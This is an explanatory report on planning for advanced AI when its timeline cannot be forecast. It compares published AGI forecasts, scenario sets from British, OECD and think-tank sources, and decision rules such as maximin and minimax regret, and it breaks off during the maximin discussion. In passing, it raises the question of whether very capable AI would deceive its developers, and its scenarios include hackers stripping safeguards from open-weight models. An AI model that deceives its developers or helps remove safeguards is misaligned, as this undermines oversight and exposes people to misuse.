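# Planning for AI when its pace cannot be forecast: scenarios, contingency plans and the evidence that they help

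## Why forecasts of AI progress do not settle what to plan for

Planning for advanced AI means deciding what to fund, build, regulate and rehearse before anyone knows when it will exist. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some capability or have some effect. People ask most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, though forecasters define it a little differently. Serious timelines for AGI currently range from next year to the second half of the century. Governments, companies and funders have to commit staff and money anyway, and they can borrow methods from defence, water management and other fields where planners have long worked with bad forecasts.

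Suppose a ministry must decide this year whether to set up a team that can test the most capable AI models, a secure site for that team, and a retraining scheme for office workers. Each needs perhaps four years before it is much use. If AI that can do nearly all office work arrives in 2027, the ministry is already late and should spend on measures it can have running within months. If such AI arrives in 2050, some of what the ministry builds now will be obsolete before anybody needs it. Because the right choice depends on the date, the ministry would naturally ask experts which is more likely.

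### How far apart the forecasts are

The earliest prominent dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone for research than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

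The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports far later dates, given by a standing panel in April and May 2026. Superforecasters are generalists with unusually good records on shorter-range questions. To meet the institute's demanding standard, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

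Two more sources give forecasts that fall between these or beyond them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Language models did the primary drafting of the review, and its human authors directed, checked and revised it. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the newest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

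| Source | When people answered | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
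| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI by the institute's definition | 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 (middle half of the estimate: 2039 to 2065) |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 |

The institute's dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast and include the other 20%, the chance of that agreement reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. The AI Impacts dates have a different weakness, which is that the sample may be unrepresentative. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues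 from which the survey drew its names.

The forecast dates differ partly because the forecasts define their targets differently. An AI could take over AI research without being able to do a lawyer's job, so the date in the first row should be early. Metaculus has to write criteria that someone can check, which narrows the target and, as Sarma and colleagues argue, probably makes its dates earlier.

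The 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates is stranger. Sarma and colleagues treat the occupation question as one about economic deployment as well as capability, but in the wording AI Impacts gives, it covers only when "machines could be built" to do the work. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, the occupation milestone ought to follow at once. The survey paper describes the reason for the gap as unclear. It looks to me like an effect of the two phrasings, which is a reason to distrust either date alone. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the previous round, merged the two questions into one estimate and found evidence that the earlier, task-based date had received far more publicity.

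Forecasters disagree a good deal even after differences in wording are accounted for. The AI Futures Project's second milestone, AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything, is if anything harder to reach than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, yet the group expects it decades sooner. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, describes three well-known forecasters who in 2023 answered the same question about AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs and gave very different medians. Sarma and colleagues attribute such disagreements to different views on whether larger versions of current methods will be enough, how fast the economy will absorb AI, and how much AI will speed up AI research.

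Forecasts changed in November because of new evidence about how much AI is speeding up AI progress. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. METR concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Lifland and colleagues infer a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive runs of their own model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

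Their earlier updates had been calmer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents evidence against a speed-up. It uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, and finds that the length of task AI can handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts implied. The best evidence for a speed-up therefore comes from one company and the best evidence against it from two others. An outside ministry cannot put them on the same scale, and it cannot re-plan a four-year programme each time a forecast changes sharply.

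Picking the right expert would also help less than one might hope, because individual experts are very unsure themselves. Ord notes that before the November update, Kokotajlo's 80% range for AI as good as top experts ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own range for AI that transforms the world runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038.

### Capability, deployment and effect

A forecast of when an AI capability will arrive can refer to at least three dates, which Sarma and colleagues distinguish. The first is when a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. The second is when people have built it into widely used products and workflows. The third, later still, is when changes in productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until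 2045 may therefore both be right.

The gaps between these dates can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. However, a count of users is evidence about the second date and provides little evidence about the third. Sufficiently capable AI might also shorten the whole sequence by helping with its own rollout.

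The ministry therefore has two dates to plan for. Its testing team has to be ready by the first, since a system that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous even before many people use it. The retraining scheme can wait for the third, which officials can track in employment figures as it happens. The first date is the hardest to observe from outside an AI company, and METR was able to make its observations because Anthropic gave it access.

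### Deep uncertainty, and two ways of planning

Risk, in the technical sense, is easier to plan for than deep uncertainty. An insurer does not know which houses will burn, but it has a good idea how many, so it can multiply probability by loss and set a premium. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the best model of how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes had set out the idea in a 2003 RAND book, where they also included disagreement about how to value the outcomes.

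AI policy seems to meet all of these conditions. American export controls on advanced chips, for example, may slow China down, or, as Ord suggests, they may by 2035 have pushed it to build a strong chip industry of its own. Which effect is larger depends partly on the timeline for AI, on which there is no agreement. People who agreed on both the effects and the timeline could still differ over how many years of delayed medical progress a given gain in safety is worth. There is also disagreement over whether planners should attach probabilities to such things at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the probabilities people give for human extinction but defend forecasting in general.

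People usually apply a forecast by settling on a best estimate and then picking the action that suits it, an approach Lempert and colleagues call predict-then-act. This works when the prediction is accurate and nobody contests it. Otherwise, in their view, the parties typically either argue about the projection and never get to the decision, or choose a solution that fails when the future turns out differently.

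Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, as Ord reads it, illustrates the second failure. It implied a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned for the most likely term would have planned for something Kokotajlo himself thought would probably not happen. Ministers can also go wrong by choosing whichever credible date suits them or by waiting until the experts agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved before the events are under way.

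The alternative is to monitor and adapt, which means acting now on what cannot wait and deciding in advance what to watch and how the plan will change in response. Lempert and colleagues describe a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan fixed 25 years of investments and left out climate change. RAND analysts tested the plan in 200 simulated futures, and in nearly 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. They then kept the same early investments but added a check every five years on the gap between projected supply and demand, with corrective action if the gap passed a set threshold. This reduced the number of futures with such overruns to about 30. The agency adopted an adaptive version with some extra early spending on recycling and on storing water for dry years, which reduced the number to 25.

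Those results come from a model, and water planning suits this approach because shortages build up over years, so a five-yearly check leaves time to respond. AI might not leave that time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress in the next few years would compress the advances of 2018–2024 into two years. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. If that happens, as Sarma and colleagues point out, annual reviews will be too slow, and there may be little room to adjust step by step.

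I think this is the most serious objection to monitoring and adapting, and it changes what the ministry should do first. If something takes longer to build than the warning is likely to last, work on it has to start before the warning. Google DeepMind faces a similar problem as a developer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say they are highly uncertain about timelines but find powerful AI by 2030 plausible, so they favour safety measures that the company could put in place quickly at any time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He wants a plan that does not assume the crucial events will come later than 2027, but that still works if they do.

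### Forecast, scenario, contingency plan

People often confuse these three, but one event can illustrate them all. "AI will probably take over AI research in 2027" is a forecast. It will turn out right or wrong, and we can score the accuracy of anyone who makes enough such forecasts.

A scenario on the same subject might describe a company that, in autumn 2027, hands most of its research to AI and keeps the resulting system in-house. The company tells the government ten weeks later, by which time a foreign intelligence service has copied the model. The ministry can test its decisions against this scenario even if nobody thinks it likely. It might discover, for example, that no law requires the company to report sooner.

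A contingency plan assigns work to be done if a particular event happens, and it can be excellent even if the event never does. For example, the event might be a developer reporting that AI does more than half of its research, a level Sarma and colleagues suggest as a signal to revise long-timeline assumptions. The testing team then gets access within two days, the security service checks for theft, and a named minister decides whether to use a stated power to halt the work.

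Mistaking a scenario for a prediction can do damage. Many outlets reported *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, as a precise prediction, and Ord worries that an uneventful 2027 would discredit a much wider group of people than the project itself.

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, as cases to prepare for if they are plausible, consequential and demanding. I mostly agree, though calling a case plausible already involves some judgement of its likelihood. A ministry with a fixed budget will also need a rough sense of likelihood to decide which cases to leave out.

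### What forecasts still do well

Forecasts are most useful when they concern a quantity that has changed steadily or when they look only a short way ahead. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and model performance has improved fairly predictably with it. That is enough for the ministry to estimate what hardware its testing team will need in two years. Investment is also some evidence of future progress, since companies are risking their own money. But the biggest spenders also make the boldest claims about timelines, and some may spend mainly because they fear falling behind a rival.

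Near-term forecasts have the advantage that they can soon be checked, though the results have been humbling. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checks a survey of one-year forecasts. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

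Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that in 18 months of forecasts, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Naam's data from inside companies suggest that this underestimation may apply more to benchmarks, which favour well-defined tasks, than to ordinary work.

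None of these scores measures skill at predicting when AGI will arrive. AGI as defined above does not yet exist, so there are no resolved forecasts to show who is good at this. One review of old predictions found, from a small dataset, that people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the prediction. Skill on short-term questions may not transfer either. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured argument. Sarma and colleagues take some comfort from surveys, Metaculus and models based on computing trends all moving to earlier dates. I take less, because the people behind all three watch the same model releases and read one another's work.

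A ministry also needs to know how the odds of an event would change if it acted, which it cannot learn from a bare 20% forecast. Conditional forecasts of this kind are harder to get, though automated forecasters might eventually help. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but did markedly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is also conditional. It assumes no substantial slowdown, so if governments slow development in response to it, nobody will find out whether it was right.

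## How sets of AI scenarios are built

A ministry that stops trying to predict when AI advances will arrive still needs specific futures to test its plans against. Five yes-or-no questions about AI have 32 possible combinations of answers, but a busy official will probably remember about five scenarios. Building a set of scenarios therefore mostly means discarding possible futures, and the main methods differ in how they do this and in how easily an outsider can check the result.

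### Two uncertainties, four futures

In the simplest method, planners pick the two uncertainties that seem to matter most and give each two outcomes. A ministry worried about office jobs might choose the pace of AI progress (fast or slow) and workers' readiness to change jobs (high or low). Combining these outcomes gives four futures, and officials write a story for each. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses a similar pair, AI advances and trends in talent, for scenarios up to 2030.

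Four scenarios in a two-by-two grid are easy to remember and draw, but the grid has no separate dimension for a third uncertainty, such as who owns the best AI. If the same few American companies own it in all four scenarios, the ministry gets no warning about tax revenue moving abroad. If ownership differs between the scenarios, nobody can tell whether ownership or unready workers caused the trouble. The two uncertainties on the grid also have to be fairly independent. If fast AI progress makes most retraining useless, the "fast and ready" corner describes a future that is barely possible.

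The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a set that varies even less. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for how AI might advance or slow down by 2030. They range from stalled to accelerated progress and draw on the OECD's trial AI Capability Indicators, according to a summary in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Ordering scenarios along a single scale helps planners find the point at which a plan fails. But a scale of AI progress cannot show why two countries with equally capable AI could have very different unemployment.

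### Combining many uncertainties and pruning them

Morphological analysis can handle more than two uncertainties. Its users list a few possible outcomes for each one, form every combination, and discard the inconsistent ones. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, used it in 2023 while preparing for that November's AI Safety Summit. More than 70 experts contributed.

For its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the Government Office for Science started with 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five: how capable the best systems are, who has access to them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how far countries cooperate. It then gave each of the five two extreme outcomes. Access, for instance, could be concentrated in big technology companies or spread among start-ups and open-source developers. This gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations.

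Staff could narrow down the 32 combinations without writing a story for each, because they compared outcomes in pairs, and five uncertainties with two outcomes each give only 40 pairs to check. Each pair appears in a quarter of the combinations, so rejecting one as incoherent removes eight combinations, even if the rejection is a mistake. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and interesting.

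The office calls its two-outcome axes an "unrealistically binary simplification". When staff wrote the five narratives, they replaced the extremes with scores from 1 to 5, which allowed some intermediate outcomes. However, the 32 futures people could vote for did not include one that was intermediate in every respect.

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, applies the method on a larger scale. The think tank listed 25 factors and kept nine, dropping those that mainly cause the others or follow from them. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomously AI can work. The nine are yes-or-no statements with thresholds. "Automated AI R&D" counts as achieved if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. That will be easier to check in 2030 than one of the British office's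 extremes, under which models are "less interpretable".

Nine yes-or-no statements can be combined in 512 ways. The centre publishes four of the rules it used to eliminate combinations, and applying those four strictly would leave 210. Staff then reduced the remaining combinations to ten storylines by grouping similar futures and asking which ones policymakers most needed to see. Much of the narrowing therefore came from judgements of relevance rather than from logical contradictions.

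One of the four rules removes futures in which powerful open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, exist without large-scale misuse. The centre says it left this combination out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and the set had to stay manageable. Another rule concerns a narrow American lead over China, which the centre defines as less than a year in its main list but as at least a year in its explanation of the rule. With yes-or-no coding, this inconsistency can delete the wrong futures, and an outsider can catch it only because the centre published its reasoning.

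The finished set has five core scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each splits into two endings. In Plateau, a leading company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors pull out and society has several calm years to adapt. If it succeeds, competitors copy the breakthrough, an open-weight version follows within months, and hackers remove its safeguards. Planners can see from the split which event to watch and roughly how long they would have to respond.

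### The British choices in 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, revises the office's earlier set. It now treats labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations, but the office appears to have reworked its old scenarios instead of filtering the combinations afresh. Four of the five new scenarios are based on earlier ones.

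The office groups the five futures by three paths for AI capability. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues at about the current rate, and AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives the scores in both editions. It lists the futures with the most open access first and simplifies the 2026 names for the uncertainties.

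| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 set** | | | | | | |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | – | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | – | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | – | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | – | 1 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| **2026 set** | | | | | | |
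| Open Frontier | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Slow Burn | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Take-Off | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Grouping scenarios by capability allows some informative comparisons between those with equally capable AI, such as Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and scarce computing power keep humans involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms replace staff, only half of those displaced find new work, and much of the profit goes to companies abroad. If a retraining scheme copes with the first scenario but fails in the second, better forecasts of AI capability would not have revealed the problem.

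The set is weaker on the gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. In all three scenarios with mid-level or high capability, use scores 4 or 5. The office acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, for example if regulation or organisational habits slow it, but none of the five scenarios describes this. The omission is odd, given how long factories took to benefit from electricity. A ministry would also most regret retraining people too early in that future.

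The office gives no likelihoods, and the Centre for Future Generations considered and rejected them. Without probabilities, officials cannot dismiss an awkward scenario because somebody has put it at 10%, and departments that disagree about timelines can still work from the same five scenarios. The British scenarios also overlap, and the office expects the real future to mix them or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have a meaningful total. But departments with fixed budgets will end up using unwritten likelihoods anyway. One compromise would be to put probabilities only on the three capability paths, which could be mutually exclusive for any given year.

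Both editions also leave out any new action by the British government. This gives every policy the same background and avoids crediting the government with measures it has not taken, but it makes the scenarios less realistic in their later years. The 2023 edition acknowledges that it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The 2026 edition seems to break this rule in its Augmented Growth scenario, which depends on safety standards agreed by allies including the Five Eyes countries, one of which is Britain. A team that tests a plan for international standards against this scenario is therefore assuming that much of the plan has already succeeded.

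Users of a scenario set can discard still more scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care treated advanced AI as a given and adapted only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. This choice suits a study of how capable AI would affect hospitals, but it does not help the department identify which investments it would regret if progress slowed.

### How the choice of futures can bias a set

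In the table, open access to AI goes with low scores for safety or security, a pattern that would be hard to notice from the stories alone. In the 2023 set, both scenarios with open access score 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with controlled access score 4 or 5. The only very open future in the 2026 set scores 2 for security. As noted above, the Centre for Future Generations removed the futures in which powerful open models do not lead to large-scale misuse.

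If an official used these sets to test a law restricting open-weight models, the law would tend to look good, because in every scenario where such models are powerful and widespread, they also do serious damage. Open Frontier does include some benefits of openness, such as low prices and less dependence on the United States. But the sets include no scenario in which open models turn out fairly safe and the law gives up those benefits for little in return. The experts may have had good reasons to expect openness and danger to go together, but the test's result partly reflects that expectation.

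The usual defence of leaving out benign futures is that a stress test should use hard cases. The Government Office for Science left them out of its 2023 set for this reason, and because most of the experts it consulted thought good outcomes would require government action. The defence is sound for testing whether a policy would survive bad conditions, but not for judging whether the policy is worth its cost, because the cost of a precaution is easiest to see in futures where nobody needed it. The office moved towards accepting this in 2026, when it added the Augmented Growth scenario to balance risks and opportunities.

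Agreement among sets from different organisations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisations share advisers. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, two of the OECD paper's authors, contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' set, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Hobbs and another of the centre's experts, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also advised on or reviewed the 2026 British set. Outside criticism still has some effect. The centre first assumed that the arms race in its scenarios would end in acute conflict, but its experts persuaded it to add an ending with a long, tense standoff.

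Authors could easily improve their scenario sets by publishing the combinations they rejected as irrelevant, so that users can restore one when their own policy depends on it. Computers can also search thousands of combinations for ones in which a plan fails. This reduces reliance on expert votes, though somebody still chooses what the computer varies.

### How quickly a set ages

The office dated its first set January 2024 and published it in April 2025. Each scenario includes "key turning points in 2025", so readers could start checking the scenarios against events almost immediately. The right-hand column below is based on the 2026 edition's account of events.

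| 2023 scenario | Turning points for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts chip supplies, and open-source developers learn to manage with less computing power | In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of Western competitors' cost |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data-centre shortages push developers towards narrow systems | Developers moved towards general-purpose agents, and the largest technology firms more than doubled capital spending between 2023 and 2025 |
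| AI "Wild West" | Competitively priced AI from authoritarian states goes on sale worldwide | China became the leader in open-weight systems |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A new architecture keeps progress going, and a medical breakthrough wins over the public | Models trained to "reason" before answering kept progress going, while the public remained both hopeful and afraid |
| AI Disappoints | Delayed products cause an AI bust and a brief financial crisis | ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025 |

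Parts of several scenarios came true together, as the office had told readers to expect. "Wild West" was the most accurate, at least on Chinese competition. But some turning points happened without others from the same scenario. Cheap, capable open models appeared without the war over chips that was supposed to prompt them, so an official waiting for the war would have missed the change.

More seriously, the bottom of the range became too low. At the lower extreme of capability for 2030, systems only respond when called on, under human oversight. In AI Disappoints, semi-autonomous agents exist by 2030, but only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use them. By June 2026 the Government Office for Science was writing that AI systems already operate with high autonomy and surpass experts in certain domains, so the lowest outcome for 2030 was out of date with more than three years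 to go. A department that used AI Disappoints as its cautious case in 2026 would have been preparing for weaker AI than its staff could already buy.

The new edition keeps the 1-to-5 scale but changes what the numbers mean. A 1 for capability now describes AI that writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Scores from the two editions are therefore not comparable, even though an annex lists the changes between them. The annex also gives the Slow Burn scenario a 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3.

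Some of the changes have little to do with events. The office raised AI use in its job-loss scenario from 3 to 5 because many firms would have to adopt AI before it could displace workers widely, which was just as true in 2023. It also replaced the market crash due in 2025, which did not happen, with milder corrections in 2028 in both slow scenarios. A crash in 2028 is possible, but if the office postpones the date in each edition, nobody can use it to test the theory behind it.

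The Centre for Future Generations stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025, and one of them, Plateau, already looks dated. It has agents becoming routine in software teams by mid-2026, which was a good guess, but it also has shortages of investment and training data nearly halting progress by late 2026. By then METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. A slowdown may still come, but it will start from a higher level than in the scenario.

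The 2026 British edition describes broad outcomes, such as which tasks people still do better than AI, instead of particular models, so that it will go out of date more slowly. This should help somewhat. Readers can also check when the authors stopped collecting evidence, which may be more than a year before publication.

### One path, told in order

An author can follow one future closely instead of sampling many, as Kokotajlo did in 2021 with *What 2026 looks like*. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress in short, dated steps and then branches into two endings, one in which developers keep racing and another in which they slow down.

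Writing a scenario as a story forces the writer to explain how each event leads to the next. A table can combine an arms race with strong safety, but a narrator has to say who paid for the safety work during the race, and when. Working this out may show that officials would have to make a decision earlier than they had supposed, or that two agencies would need the same experts in the same week.

Detail makes the whole story less probable, though. If a path contains 20 events and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all 20 happen is about 12%. Yet added detail can often make a story feel more likely to readers. This may be partly why so many outlets treated *AI 2027* as a precise prediction.

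Dated steps let readers check a scenario against events. When the AI Futures Project compared the 2025 part of its story with what happened, it found that the measurable quantities had moved more slowly than in the story, while most of the qualitative description held up. The group has since moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher back into 2027, so the final assessment may differ. The early chapters mainly test the pace of progress and provide little evidence about the claims that matter most to governments, such as whether very capable AI would deceive its developers or how Washington and Beijing would respond.

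Naam's figures on the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google, described earlier, are evidence against any path that extends the fastest benchmark trends. The British office is also cautious about benchmarks. It notes that METR's measurements come from structured fields such as software engineering, and it does not base its high-capability scenarios on any single benchmark. Extending a trend is riskier in a single path than in a set of scenarios, because a single path offers no slower alternative if the trend slows.

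In October 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed "scenario scrutiny", which uses such stories to examine policies. Under this proposal, anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it is adopted and works. For example, a rule might require AI companies to tell the ministry when AI does more than half of their research. In the story, a company's engineers start to suspect in March that they have passed that level, but they disagree about how to measure it. The lawyers report it in June. The ministry's testing team asks for access and learns that the system is in another country, where the ministry has no powers. By writing the story, the author has found that the rule needs an agreed measure, a deadline and a treaty, none of which it originally included.

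If a policy's own supporters cannot write a believable story in which it succeeds, that is strong evidence against it. A believable success story is weaker evidence for the policy, because its author decides how chance events turn out. The exercise would be fairer if an opponent of the policy wrote the other side's moves. Setting the same policy in each of the five British scenarios would also make it fairer, and would combine the detail of a single story with the variety of several scenarios.

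### When a scenario changes the future it describes

A published scenario can influence what happens. An investor who reads that one company may soon automate its own research has a reason to fund that company, which can then buy more chips and automate its research sooner. In the scenario Take-Off, even a small lead in AI could leave an adversary defenceless, and states act recklessly for fear of permanent disadvantage. Real governments and their military planners might do the same after reading it, whether or not AI could give anyone such an advantage.

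The Centre for Future Generations discarded futures with an escalating race between the United States and China but no automated AI research. It reasoned that governments would probably not treat AI as so urgent without the gains from automation. But governments act on what they believe their rivals will soon have, so a race that starts from exaggerated expectations seems at least as plausible as several of the futures the centre kept.

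It is hard to establish how much scenarios add to the hype. The leading AI companies already say they aim to build AGI and have invested billions in it, so a think tank's story probably affects investment less than a successful product launch does. Publicity can also have the opposite effect, when a frightening story persuades people to prevent what it describes. The British office encourages this by asking policy teams whether their own proposals make particular scenarios more likely. Keeping scenarios confidential would avoid encouraging a race, but it would also prevent outside criticism. The first British set was more than a year old when it was published.

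Authors have more control over which responses their stories help readers imagine. *AI 2027* has an ending in which developers slow down, and in the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenarios a major AI incident leads to much slower growth in the computing power used for training. The 2026 British set has strong international cooperation only in Augmented Growth, where AI is about as capable as an average person. Take-Off, the only scenario in which AI goes well beyond that, describes an arms race, so a minister who expects such AI will find no cooperative alternative in the set.

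## Choosing an action without agreed probabilities

A minister who has five scenarios and three proposals still has to choose a proposal. If officials agreed on how likely each scenario was, they could average each proposal's results, weighted by those likelihoods, and pick the proposal with the highest average. Without that agreement, they need another rule. Statisticians and economists worked out most of the candidate rules around 1950, and different rules can favour different proposals given the same results.

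In the invented table below, a ministry scores three actions from 0 to 100 in three scenarios. A higher score means a better result after costs.

| Action | Fast AI progress | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 55 | 90 |
| Broad preparation | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| Emergency programme | 70 | 60 | 45 |

Waiting means spending almost nothing until AI has visible effects. Broad preparation means funding a small testing team and a modest retraining scheme, and the emergency programme means building everything at once. The scores already include value judgements, such as how much unemployment a policy must prevent to justify spending a billion pounds, and no decision rule can settle disagreements about them. The table also assumes that the ministry's choice does not affect the pace of AI, which is a safe assumption for a small country but not for a government with power over the leading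 AI companies.

### Six rules, three answers

In the formulas, u(a, s) is the score of action a in scenario s, p(s) is the probability of that scenario, and n is the number of scenarios. The chosen action is the one with the highest result, except under minimax regret, where it is the one with the lowest.

| Rule | Formula for action a | Wait | Broad | Emergency | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
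| Expected value | Σ p(s) × u(a, s) | – | – | – | Depends on p(s) |
| Equal weighting | Σ u(a, s) ÷ n | 50 | 63.3 | 58.3 | Broad preparation |
| Maximin | min u(a, s) | 5 | 40 | 45 | Emergency programme |
| Hurwicz's rule, α = 0.6 | α × max u(a, s) + (1 − α) × min u(a, s) | 56 | 61 | 60 | Broad preparation |
| Hurwicz's rule, α = 1 (pure optimism) | max u(a, s) | 90 | 75 | 70 | Wait |
| Minimax regret | max [best score in s − u(a, s)] | 65 | 30 | 45 | Broad preparation |
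| Satisficing, minimum 45 | number of scenarios with u(a, s) ≥ 45 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Emergency programme |

Of these rules, only expected value requires officials to supply probabilities.

Equal weighting gives each of n scenarios a probability of 1/n, which Sinn (1980) defended as the wise course under complete ignorance. But the result depends on how officials divide up the future. Suppose they split the fast scenario in two, one led by an American company and one by a Chinese company, with the same scores in both. Fast progress now has half the total weight, although nothing about the world has changed, and the emergency programme beats broad preparation by 61.25 to 57.5. A department that averaged results across the five British scenarios of 2026, only one of which has fast progress, would give fast progress a 20% chance, although nobody had argued for that number.

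Maximin ranks actions by their worst results. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it in *Statistical Decision Functions Which Minimize the Maximum Risk* (1945). He adapted it from John von Neumann's game theory by treating nature as an opponent, according to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*. Assuming an opponent makes sense when the danger is a hostile intelligence service that will look for the ministry's weakest point, but nobody sets the pace of AI progress in order to hurt the ministry. A central objection, as Puppe and Schlag (2006) put it, is that maximin takes into account only the state with the lowest payoffs, however low these are. In the table, maximin favours the emergency programme for its five-point advantage in the worst case (45 against 40), even though the programme gives up 15 and 30 points in the other two scenarios.

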